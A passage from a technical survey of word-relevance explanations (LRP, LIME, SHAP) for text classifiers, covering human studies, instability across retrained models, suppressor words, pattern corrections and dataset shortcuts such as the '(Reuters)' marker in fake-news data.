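| Random word groups | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

For wrongly classified Amazon reviews, participants could not tell from LRP's single words which class the network had chosen. Yet most of these reviews contained evidence for the wrong class, since LIME's words pointed to it.

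The two methods explain different quantities, which may account for part of the gap. LIME identifies words whose removal lowers the probability of the predicted class, and this probability depends on the scores of all classes. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni applied LRP to the score of the predicted class alone, so LRP's top words may not be the ones that favoured that class over the others.

Subtracting one class's relevance scores from another's restores the comparison between the two classes, which helps to explain a mistake. Suppose a linear classifier with zero bias for both classes puts a post about eye surgery in the space group instead of the medicine group, because the post contains "orbit", which surgeons use to mean the eye socket.

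| Word | Relevance for space (predicted) | Relevance for medicine (true) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| orbit | +0.60 | −0.10 | +0.70 |
| pressure | +0.20 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| surgeon | −0.05 | +0.35 | −0.40 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When the target is the predicted class, "orbit" and "pressure" both seem to have caused the mistake. Targeting the true class shows that the classifier also found evidence for medicine in "surgeon" and "pressure". Only the difference between the two explanations shows that "pressure" slightly favoured medicine and that "orbit" alone caused the mistake. Without "orbit", medicine would win by 0.60 to 0.15.

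All three columns correctly describe what the classifier did, but none of them shows that "orbit" refers to space in this post. Someone looking for the cause of an error should therefore use the difference, or at least look at both classes.

For a class word list, the target should be the class on the document's label. Horn and colleagues do this, including for documents the classifier got wrong. If they used the predicted class instead, the eye surgery post would add 0.60 to "orbit" on the space list, and the list would describe the texts that the classifier classifies as space. Leaving out the misclassified documents would not be a good solution either. In the hotel example, it would remove 40 per cent of the fake reviews from the other cities, the ones that least match the patterns the classifier learned for fakes.

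Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also tested whether explanations help people correct the network's predictions. This third task used predictions made with less than 70 per cent confidence. Participants saw each prediction, the strongest evidence for and against it, and the class probabilities, but not the text. They then guessed the true class.

In one case, the network gave a computer science abstract a probability of 0.48 of being physics and only 0.07 of being computer science. LRP's evidence for physics included "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients", which are machine learning terms. The participant recognised them and confidently chose computer science. Participants rarely corrected the network this way. When the network was wrong, most participants accepted its prediction, so LRP with word groups scored −0.43 on Amazon and −0.26 on arXiv. Random words scored −0.43 and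 −0.30.

### Later studies with people

More recent studies give little reason to think that people can judge a classifier from highlighted words. In a small laboratory study, Qu and colleagues showed eight people the hotel classifier's predictions for genuine and fake Chicago reviews, with words such as "Chicago" highlighted. All eight found the highlights confusing, even though the classifier was good, with an F1 of 0.88. They either ignored the highlights or made up reasons for them, often wrong ones.

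*Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) takes its title from another odd word in a text classifier. "Problems" can predict positive sentiment because it appears in phrases like "no problems". A reader who took odd words as a sign of a poor classifier would have wrongly rejected both classifiers.

Explanations of better classifiers may still highlight sensible-looking words more often. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) compares three models that detect hate speech. The most accurate one, which beat the weakest by 8.9 percentage points, also relied most on the words that human annotators had marked as their reasons. The comparison covers only three models, and anyone who has such annotations also has labels and can measure accuracy directly.

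*Conversational Explanations* (2025) tests whether people can use explanations to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. However, the test only includes images for which the more accurate classifiers had the more reasonable explanations, so good results would not show that explanations usually reveal which classifier is better.

People struggle to learn a classifier's behaviour even from perfect explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people artificial time series with heatmaps meant to mark the part that a simulated AI used. The heatmaps overlapped with the true region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice rounds, participants had to predict the AI's decisions.

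Participants did worse when the heatmaps were 70 or 55 per cent correct than when they were fully correct, but even then only some predicted well above chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. A reader may therefore misunderstand a classifier even if every relevance score is faithful.

Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong predictions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people predictions by the language model GPT-4o about whether a person earned above a certain income or a pupil would pass a course. Some participants also saw a written explanation, which made them follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI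 Decision-Making* (2023) reports the same pattern for explanations based on input features, which are more like highlighted words than written explanations are.

But the results depend on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier text experiments and concludes that explanations could add something to people's own judgement when they are spotting deceptive reviews, but almost nothing when they are judging sentiment. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) finds that people's ability to overrule a wrong prediction varied with the task and the kind of help they got. In one task, people made the fewest corrections with written explanations and the most with plain probabilities, but the difference was not statistically significant.

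Examples seem to work better than highlighted features. The 2023 study on human intuition found that people made better decisions when they saw similar cases. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they were not expected to know. Each digit came with the classifier's prediction and three training images from the predicted class. One group saw the images most similar to the digit, and the other saw images more typical of the class.

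On a five-point scale of correctness, the second group rated wrong predictions 2.49 on average, and the first group rated them 2.83. Both groups rated correct predictions about 4.3. Typical examples made it easier to see that the digit did not belong. The same could be done with text by showing the eye surgery post next to a few typical posts from the space newsgroup.

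## Why equally accurate classifiers highlight different words

Two classifiers can do equally well on every accuracy test and still give the same words conflicting scores. Accuracy depends only on the class scores. Each class score is a sum of word contributions, and very different contributions can add up to the same score.

### What accuracy leaves open

Suppose "San" and "Francisco" always occur together in a collection, with equal tf-idf values. Three linear classifiers differ only in their weights for these two words. In a document where both words have the value 0.3, LRP gives these scores:

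| Weights for "San" and "Francisco" | Relevance of "San" | Relevance of "Francisco" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 5 and −4 | 1.50 | −1.20 | 0.30 |

As with "Hong" and "Kong" earlier, the documents determine only the sum of the two weights, so testing on them cannot distinguish the three classifiers. But "Francisco" is irrelevant in the first classifier, evidence for the class in the second, and strong evidence against it in the third. All these scores are faithful because LRP is exact for a linear classifier. Only documents that contain one word without the other, such as posts about San Diego, could help to choose between the weights.

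In practice, the training method determines which of the three classifiers results. Many methods penalise the sum of the squared weights, which is 1, 0.5 and 41 for the three classifiers, so they produce the equal split. A penalty on the absolute weights, which add up to 1, 1 and 9, rules out the third classifier but is the same for the other two. With a squared penalty, a linear classifier has a single best set of weights, and training finds it every time. The word list is therefore always the same, but the split of credit between the words comes from the penalty rather than from the texts.

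Accuracy constrains word contributions even less than this example suggests, because a prediction depends only on which class scores highest. If a film review contains ten words of praise, a classifier can ignore half of them and still classify it correctly.

In a neural network, one word's contribution can also depend on the other words. The convolutional network described earlier keeps only the strongest response of each filter, and LRP gives all of the filter's relevance to the word that produced it. Suppose two such networks each have one filter, which covers one word at a time and has an output weight of 2:

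| | Response to "orbit" | Response to "spacecraft" | Class score | Relevance of "orbit" | Relevance of "spacecraft" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 3.0 | 2.9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Network B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A slight difference between the filters moves all the relevance from one word to the other and leaves the class score unchanged.

Chance can decide which of these networks a developer gets. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the documents in random order. Many developers also use dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting. A number called the seed determines all these random choices. Training with a different seed produces a network with different weights, but often about the same accuracy. Researchers call this existence of many about equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give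 conflicting accounts of the same event.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues separated the three sources of chance by training sets of 100 networks in which only the initial weights, only the order of the data or only the dropout varied. They then compared the inputs that LRP and three other methods rated most relevant. On three datasets of numerical measurements, changing the initial weights generally reduced agreement the most. On two image datasets, the effects of the three sources differed less.

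### Two hundred versions of one classifier

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, measured how much the seed affects relevance propagation on text. They used 10,000 French articles, half news and half opinion, from the website of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF. They took CamemBERT, a transformer already trained on a large body of French text, and fine-tuned it 200 times on the same 8,000 labelled articles with the same settings, changing only the seed. Accuracy on 1,000 test articles ranged from 93.1 to 96.6 per cent.

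They then selected the 100 most accurate classifiers, whose accuracies ranged from 95.4 to 96.6 per cent. They judged this difference too small to be statistically significant, so accuracy was no reason to prefer one over another. They computed each classifier's explanation for two short news texts on which the classifiers agreed. They divided the 100 explanations of each text into two sets of 50, joined each set into one long list of scores and correlated the two lists. The correlation would be 1 for identical explanations and about 0 for unrelated ones.

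| Classifiers | Accuracy | Correlation, first text | Correlation, second text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 93.1 to 96.6% | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 100 most accurate | 95.4 to 96.6% | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 50 most accurate | 95.7 to 96.6% | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Keeping only the 100 most accurate of the 200 classifiers hardly improved the agreement. For these 100, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 0.07 to 0.23 and from 0.35 to 0.49. But even the worst of the 200 was quite accurate, so the study cannot show whether poor classifiers would disagree more.

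The explanations differ enough to change what a reader would conclude. For a news article about a parliamentary motion, two of the classifiers relied mainly on punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks. A third relied on nouns such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". A reader could take either explanation as a sensible account of how news differs from opinion.

For comparison, Bogaert and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, including adjectives, numbers, quotation marks and first-person pronouns, and it reached 88.9 per cent accuracy. Training always produces the same weights, so a text always gets the same explanation. As with "San" and "Francisco", this consistency doesn't show that the weights divide the credit correctly among the features.

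Bogaert and colleagues then used the unstable explanations to improve the stable model. For each of ten CamemBERT classifiers, they averaged the relevance of each word over the test articles. They kept the words that ranked in the top 100 for at least five of the ten. The news list contained days of the week, "according to" and many verbs of quotation, such as "specifies". The opinion list included "imagine", "disaster", "in short" and the exclamation mark. They turned patterns in these lists into nine new features, such as the proportion of quoting verbs, and tested the enriched model on the RTBF articles and on 1,000 articles from the newspaper *Le Soir*.

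| Model | RTBF | *Le Soir* |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 19 features | 88.9% | 76.8% |
| Logistic regression, 28 features | 89.6% | 80.6% |
| Best CamemBERT result | 96.6% | 90.5% |

The gain is statistically significant on *Le Soir* but not on RTBF. *Le Soir* is also the better test, because the new features came from words in the RTBF test articles. The result suggests that words which recur across classifiers contain information about the classes. But the gain also depended partly on the researchers recognising "specifies" and "affirms" as verbs of quotation.

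### How much of the disagreement comes from the method

The correlations of 0.15 and 0.42 come from only two news texts and differ too much for either to be taken as typical. Bogaert and colleagues also used a single variant of relevance propagation, designed for transformers. An error in its propagation rules could exaggerate small differences between networks.

LRP always gives the same scores for the same network and text, so it cannot have created the differences by itself. Some other methods can give different scores on each run. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested versions of SHAP that estimate scores from random samples. When they ran SHAP twice on the same trained model and loan application, the two lists of the three most important inputs shared no inputs.

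The choice of explanation method affects how stable a network's explanations appear. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* compares three networks that classify chest X-rays almost perfectly. InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations under one method, and DenseNet201 did under another.

Other researchers have found much better agreement between networks when using LRP. In *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, Wu and Ong (2021) fine-tuned BERT twice, from different initial weights, on each of four collections of sentiment-labelled reviews and tweets. The LRP scores of the two versions had correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. However, Wu and Ong used a different LRP variant and ignored the sign of the scores, so a word could count for the class in one network and against it in the other without lowering the correlation much. They also compared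 only two networks per collection. The task may matter too, since sentiment often depends on a few strong words, whereas many small features distinguish news from opinion.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) report results between these in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They fine-tuned four transformers twice on each of four text collections, changing only the initial weights of the layers on top of the pretrained network. For texts that both versions labelled the same, they compared the top quarter of the words from each version. Their measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. In a text of 20 words, each list has five words, and if the lists share three, the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43.

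They also compared each trained classifier with one whose top layers still had random weights. The averages over all 16 combinations were these:

| Explanation method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

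With plain gradients, a trained classifier's word list agreed with an untrained classifier's as well as with another trained classifier's. Most of that agreement must come from the pretrained network that all the classifiers shared, not from what they learned about the classes. High agreement between two word lists is therefore weak evidence unless lists from untrained classifiers agree less. Zafar and colleagues did not test LRP, so its result on this comparison is unknown.

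Equally accurate classifiers may highlight different words because the texts are redundant. A review often praises a film in several ways, and each classifier can rely on different ones.

### Why some texts give more stable explanations

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) studied when LRP explanations become unstable. They fine-tuned 200 transformers for each task, selected 100 with similar accuracy, and correlated each explanation with the average of the other 99.

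These correlations are higher than those between single explanations because averaging partly cancels out chance differences. If every explanation is a shared pattern plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.42 between single explanations corresponds to about 0.65 with the average. The figures in the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

In the first task, every sentence had ten words and contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the class. All classifiers reached 100 per cent accuracy. Their explanations were almost identical, with high relevance only for the name, which is good evidence that LRP works in this simple case. When Loncour and colleagues shuffled the words of each sentence and retrained the classifiers, agreement between the explanations fell slightly.

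The second task kept the "John" sentences but replaced "James" with a random word, so the absence of "John" defined the other class. Accuracy was again perfect, but explanations for the class without "John" were much less stable, with correlations around 0.7. LRP can give relevance only to words that are in the text, so it had to divide the score among words that did not matter. Even a classifier with perfect accuracy can have stable explanations for one class and unstable ones for another.

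In the third comparison, which used real texts, classifiers that separated astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts had more stable explanations than those that separated French news from opinion. This difference between tasks was the largest of the three effects, and the effect of shuffling was the smallest. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the tasks differed because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies. But the classifiers for abstracts were also more accurate, at 99.8 against about 96 per cent, and the abstracts were shorter and in another language, so the cause remains uncertain.

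### Different kinds of model

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared different kinds of model, rather than one network retrained with different seeds, on 24 datasets. Four of the models combine many decision trees, and the fifth is logistic regression. For test cases that all five models labelled the same way, Thackshanaramana ranked the inputs by their SHAP scores and compared the rankings for every pair of models. In 35.4 per cent of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, which the study counts as substantial disagreement. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression.

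A second comparison added neural networks:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Substantial disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear model and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Tree model and neural network | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Thackshanaramana also offers a theorem to explain why tree models and linear models disagree. It applies when the true relationship contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on another. A tree model can learn the interaction, and its SHAP score for one input then depends on the other inputs, which cannot happen in a linear model. According to the theorem, the two kinds of model will still rank the inputs differently in some cases, however much training data they have.

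Suppose "good" and "not" each occur independently in half of all reviews. The true sentiment is +1 for a review with "good" alone, −1 for one with both words and 0 for one without "good". The table gives the SHAP scores for a model that has learned this rule and for the linear model with the best least-squares fit to the rule.

| Review | Rule: "good" | Rule: "not" | Linear: "good" | Linear: "not" |
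|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" without "not" | +0.25 | +0.75 | 0 | +0.5 |
| "good" with "not" | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.5 |

SHAP compares a review with the average review, so even the absence of "not" gets a score. Both models classify the first review as positive and the second as negative. But the linear model gives "good" no weight, because the word raises the sentiment in half of the reviews and lowers it in the other half.

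Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the theorem does not explain why two neural networks disagree so often. In the experiments, two models of one tree type, XGBoost, agreed perfectly when trained on the same data with different seeds. Thackshanaramana takes this as proof that chance plays no part in the gap, but XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings, so the two models were probably identical.

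The models gave the selected cases the same labels, but their overall accuracy differed. The tree models averaged about 82 or 83 per cent and logistic regression 79.2, so logistic regression may have missed some of what the others learned. Two models with the same overall accuracy, like the SVM and the convolutional network on the newsgroup posts, would be a fairer comparison.

The study covers tabular data with two classes and does not test LRP. The gap between the two kinds of pair was only 0.08 with LIME, compared with 0.26 with SHAP, so its size depends on the method. The central argument still applies to LRP, because a linear classifier gives a word the same relevance whenever the word has the same value, while a network can give it different relevance. One of the 24 datasets, CNAE-9, consists of texts represented by 856 features. Its rate of substantial disagreement was 61.4 per cent,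 compared with 12.3 per cent for a banknote dataset with four features.

### Averaging over retrained classifiers

The obvious remedy is to train the classifier several times with different seeds and average the relevance scores. How many times depends on how well single explanations agree. If their correlation is r and the differences between them are independent noise, two separate averages of k explanations have a correlation of

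k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

For the two news texts of Bogaert and colleagues, this gives:

| Explanations in each average | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Ten classifiers would be enough for a fairly stable explanation of the second text but not of the first. Fine-tuning CamemBERT took about eight minutes per seed, so ten versions take about 80 minutes and 100 take about 13 hours. A class word list may need fewer classifiers because it already combines many documents, but the studies above did not test this, since they measured agreement only on individual texts or cases.

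A linear classifier with a single solution learns the same weights whatever the seed, but training it on different random samples of the documents produces different weights. *Can we Agree?* (2023) uses this technique, known as bagging, and reports that explanations from different good models agree better as the amount of data grows.

Averaging the relevance scores across classifiers suits someone who wants to know what distinguishes the texts. If all the relevance falls on "San" in half the classifiers and on "Francisco" in the other half, the two words have equal average scores, which is reasonable because both mark the class equally well. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) finds that a set of models can come closer to the true importance of the inputs than a single model. But the average doesn't describe any of the individual classifiers, so someone who wants to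 know why a particular classifier rejected an application needs that classifier's own scores.

An average over classifiers can also hide distinct groups. If half the classifiers rely on punctuation and half on political nouns, the average looks as if every classifier uses a bit of both. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert) therefore recommends reporting the average correlation with the mean explanation together with a box plot of each word's scores. The paper leaves open whether such groups exist in its own data.

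Training only CamemBERT's final layers and leaving the rest unchanged also made explanations much more stable. The seven most relevant words of a text were collected from each of 100 classifiers. The partly trained classifiers produced only ten different words in total, while the fully trained ones produced most of the words in the text. Freezing the lower layers reduces the variation between classifiers, but it also limits what they can learn about the task.

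A stricter remedy is to keep only the features that have positive relevance in nearly all classifiers. Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, did this for LRP on images. They created 100 variants of a trained network by switching off random neurons, which requires no retraining, and took the 5th percentile of each pixel's scores. A pixel whose 5th percentile is positive has positive relevance in about 95 per cent of the variants. In a photograph of a castle, ordinary LRP also marked a lamppost as relevant, but the 5th-percentile scores did not. The pixels with the highest 5th-percentile scores also mattered more to the network than those with the highest ordinary LRP scores, since deleting them lowered the class score faster.

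Requiring every classifier to agree can exclude relevant words. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) proposes calling an input's contribution positive only if it is positive in every model of nearly equal quality. Among the three classifiers at the start of this section, "San" would qualify and "Francisco" would not, although both words mark the class equally well. A fourth classifier that gave "San" a weight of 0 and "Francisco" a weight of 1 would rule out "San" too. The same problem affects synonyms. If each classifier relies on one of three interchangeable words at random, each word appears on about a third of the classifiers' lists, so a rule that requires a word to appear on half the lists usually removes all three. Adding up the scores of interchangeable words before comparing classifiers avoids this.

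Selecting words that recur across classifiers also does not remove those that every classifier learns from the same peculiarity of the training texts. Bogaert and colleagues regard "parking" and "Flemish" as artefacts of the RTBF articles, yet both words passed their five-out-of-ten rule.

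## Words that help an accurate classifier but do not characterise the class

Even the words that all accurate classifiers rely on can include suppressor words and shortcuts. A suppressor word is unrelated to the class but helps the classifier by cancelling noise in another word. A shortcut is a name, header or source marker that predicts the class in one collection but not elsewhere. In both cases the classifier does well on held-out documents and LRP divides its score correctly, but a reader would be wrong to take the word as typical of the class.

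### A word that cancels noise

Suppose the value of "orbit" in a post is s + d, where s is 1 for posts about space and 0 for all others, and d measures the post's wordiness. The value of "the" is d alone. A linear classifier with weights of 1 and −1 subtracts the second value from the first and recovers s exactly. For a wordy post about space, with s = 1 and d = 2, the values are 3 and 2, so the relevance scores are 3 for "orbit" and −2 for "the".

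This example is invented, but *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses the same construction for brain recordings. One channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat.

The table shows four kinds of post, which are equally common.

| Post | Value of "orbit" | Value of "the" | Relevance of "orbit" | Relevance of "the" | Class score |
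|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other topic, brief | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Other topic, wordy | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Space, brief | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Space, wordy | 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

"The" has the same values in posts about space as in other posts, so a classifier given only this word would do no better than chance. A classifier given only "orbit" would get 75 per cent right, because a post with a value of 2 could be a brief one about space or a wordy one about something else. Adding "the", which indicates how wordy the post is, raises accuracy to 100 per cent. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains such cases causally: topic and wordiness both influence "orbit", so once the value of "orbit" is known, wordiness carries information about the topic.

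Requiring high accuracy does not prevent this problem. The classifier with 75 per cent accuracy ignores "the", so its word list is cleaner. The perfect classifier gives "the" a negative score in every post, and a reader would naturally conclude that the word is rarer in posts about space.

A suppressor can also get a positive score and appear among the typical words of a class. The scaling of tf-idf values described earlier makes this plausible, because one prominent word lowers the values of all the others. Suppose "wrote", which introduces quoted text, has the value d and lowers the value of "orbit" to 2 + s − d. To recover s, the classifier has to add the two values, with a bias of −2. In a post about space with d = 2, "orbit" gets a relevance of 1 and "wrote" gets 2.

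Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived how large the suppressor's weight is in the best possible classifier for two features with normally distributed noise:

weight of suppressor / weight of informative feature = −c × s₁ / s₂

Here c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the informative feature's, with the opposite sign. If c is negative, the suppressor's weight is positive. In one example by Haufe and colleagues, the informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the other channel has a correlation of only 0.04. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first,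 and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

The usual checks do not detect suppressors. Wilming and colleagues showed that deletion tests and permutation importance both rate them as important. A suppressor helps to predict new data, unlike the random inputs in Molnar and colleagues' simulation, so shuffling its values makes predictions worse.

### Turning weights into patterns

Haufe and colleagues wanted to prevent researchers from reading a classifier's weights as a map of the brain. A surgeon who did so might cut in the wrong place. They distinguish a classifier's weights, which specify how to extract the class from the data, from what they call a pattern, which specifies how strongly the class shows up in each input. For a classifier with a single output, the pattern is

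pattern of word i = covariance(value of word i, class score) / variance(class score)

The covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It follows from the weights and the covariances among the words, so the correction needs the training documents as well as the classifier. In the four posts, "orbit" has a variance of 0.5, "the" has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.25:

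| Word | Weight | Covariance with the class score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| orbit | 1 | (1 × 0.5) + (−1 × 0.25) = 0.25 | 1 |
| the | −1 | (1 × 0.25) + (−1 × 0.25) = 0 | 0 |

The variance of the class score is also 0.25, so the patterns are 1 and 0. These are the amounts by which the two values rise when the topic changes to space.

The correction also determines how to divide credit between words that always occur together. The three classifiers for "San" and "Francisco" had different weights but the same class score, and the two words have identical values, so the correction gives both words the same pattern under all three.

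According to Haufe and colleagues, weights are proportional to patterns only if the inputs are uncorrelated, which rarely happens in brain data. Uncorrelated inputs are hardly more likely in text, where topic, style and length affect many words at once. Forcing most weights to zero does not solve the problem, because the best classifier may need the suppressor.

For a classifier trained by unpenalised least squares, a word's covariance with the class score equals its covariance with the labels. This covariance is proportional to the word's average value in the class minus its average value in the other documents. That difference can be calculated without training a classifier, so a word list based on it does not depend on classifier accuracy. The same is true of Horn and colleagues' comparison of document shares.

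Subtracting each word's average value, the simpler correction described earlier for common words, is enough to remove suppressors from a class word list. The word "the" then has a total of zero because it is equally frequent in both classes, although it still gets −0.5 in a single wordy post. The subtraction also leaves "Francisco" with a negative total if its weight is −4, whereas the pattern does not.

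Patterns can also mislead, because they consider one word at a time. In the earlier example of film reviews, "good" is relevant to sentiment, but its pattern is zero because "not" reverses its effect, leaving no covariance between "good" and the sentiment.

### Tests with known suppressors

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested explanation methods on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. They placed the class signal in the upper left and lower left corners, and a strong source of noise in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore had no connection with the class, but a classifier could use it to reduce the noise in the upper left. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images for each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them.

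With no signal, accuracy on new images was 50 per cent and no method did better than chance at finding the relevant pixels. With the strongest signal, accuracy was nearly perfect, and LRP improved to what Wilming and colleagues call moderate performance. Higher accuracy therefore helped, as Horn and colleagues would expect. But LRP, LIME and several other methods still marked the upper right corner, and LRP gave it more relevance than the lower left corner, which contained only signal. The pattern method and its extension to neural networks, PatternNet, did best and scored close to perfect.

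The comparison favours the pattern method because Wilming and colleagues generated the images with the kind of linear model that the method assumes. They also averaged the absolute values of the scores, so a suppressor's scores could not cancel out when it counted for the class in some images and against it in others. Suppressors might rank somewhat lower in a word list that adds up signed scores. The experiment still shows that near-perfect accuracy does not keep suppressors out of LRP scores, even for linear classifiers, where LRP makes no errors of its own.

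Text benchmarks with known relevant words are rarer. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) contains female, male and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle" in the male version. The task is to tell the three versions apart. Only the altered words are related to the class, because all other words are the same in each version. In a harder variant, only the words for the sentence's subject change, so "Aunt" stays.

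Wilming and colleagues trained several versions of BERT on these sentences and measured what share of the importance each explanation method gave to the altered words. On the easier variant, these versions were between 98.7 and 99.8 per cent accurate, yet the altered words often received little more than a quarter of the importance. On the harder variant, most methods gave them less than a quarter. In one sentence, a method that multiplies the gradient by the input gave high importance to "she" for one version of BERT and to the name "Bella" for another, though the two versions were 99.8 and 99.7 per cent accurate.

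None of the methods matched a simple baseline that does not use BERT, the covariance between a word's tf-idf value and the label. This baseline suits the task because each altered word indicates the class by itself. Explanations were clearly better for a small attention network without pretraining than for BERT, and gradient times input came close to the baseline. Wilming and colleagues attribute part of BERT's poor results to gender associations it learned from other texts.

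They did not test LRP. A word list would be unreliable if BERT used the wrong words or if the methods misidentified the words it used, and their results cannot distinguish between these faults because the benchmark records only which words are related to the class.

### A correction for non-linear models

In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the rest of the document, so a single pattern for the whole collection is not enough. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduced PatternLocal, which computes a separate pattern for each input. It first approximates the model near that input with a linear one, as LIME does. It then gives more weight to training examples near the input and measures how each feature varies with the output of the linear approximation.

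Their example has three inputs, s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d. The class depends only on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so the third input is a suppressor. The best classifier removes d from the first two inputs and multiplies the results. If s₁ is 1, s₂ is 3 and d is 2, the inputs are 3, 1 and 2, and the linear approximation has weights of 3, 1 and −2. An explanation based on these weights gives the suppressor more importance than the second input. However, the three contributions of d to the covariance between the suppressor and the linear output are in the ratio 3, −1 and −2, so they add up to zero.

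PatternLocal also did better than other explanation methods on artificial images and brain scans with artificial lesions. In one image task, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings on images where they knew the relevant pixels, which a user with real data could not do.

They did not test it on text, and they warn that it needs enough training examples near each input and features that mean the same thing in every example. A bag of words meets the second requirement because each entry always stands for the same word, but a sequence of embeddings does not, because the same position can hold different words in different posts.

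### Markers that work in one collection

Unlike a suppressor, a shortcut really is associated with the class, at least in the collection at hand. A widely used collection of fake and real news contains 23,481 fake articles and 21,417 real ones. As *FakeSwarm* (2023) describes, its compilers took all the real articles from the website of the news agency Reuters and the fake ones from various sites that fact-checkers had flagged. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) counted how many articles contain the marker "(Reuters)":

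| | Articles | With "(Reuters)" |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 21,417 | 99.21% |
| Fake | 23,481 | 0.04% |

Labelling an article real if it contains "(Reuters)" and fake otherwise would classify 99.6 per cent of the collection correctly. The best of four trained classifiers got 99.1 per cent of 7,766 test articles right, so its accuracy is no evidence that it learned anything about fake news beyond that marker.

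A larger test set would not expose the marker. Random splitting puts it in the test articles as often as in the training articles, so a classifier that relies on it still scores well. Cross-validation gave the same result as the single split because every part of the collection contains the marker. Retraining on shuffled labels would not expose it either, since that test only shows whether the texts and labels are connected in some way. Only documents without the marker, such as a test set from another source, could lower the score.

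The pattern correction does not remove shortcuts either. "(Reuters)" has a very high covariance with the class, and any count of words inside and outside the class would put it at the top. That ranking correctly describes this particular collection but is useless for learning how fake news differs from real news.

*FakeSwarm* reports that articles beginning with "Reuters" were always real, and removes the source information before training. This removes the most obvious marker, but all the real articles still come from one agency, and a classifier can probably recognise its house style.

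### How relevance scores expose a shortcut

The best-known shortcut that LRP has revealed is in image classification. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was an older type that feeds summary statistics of an image into a linear SVM. The Clever Hans of the title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

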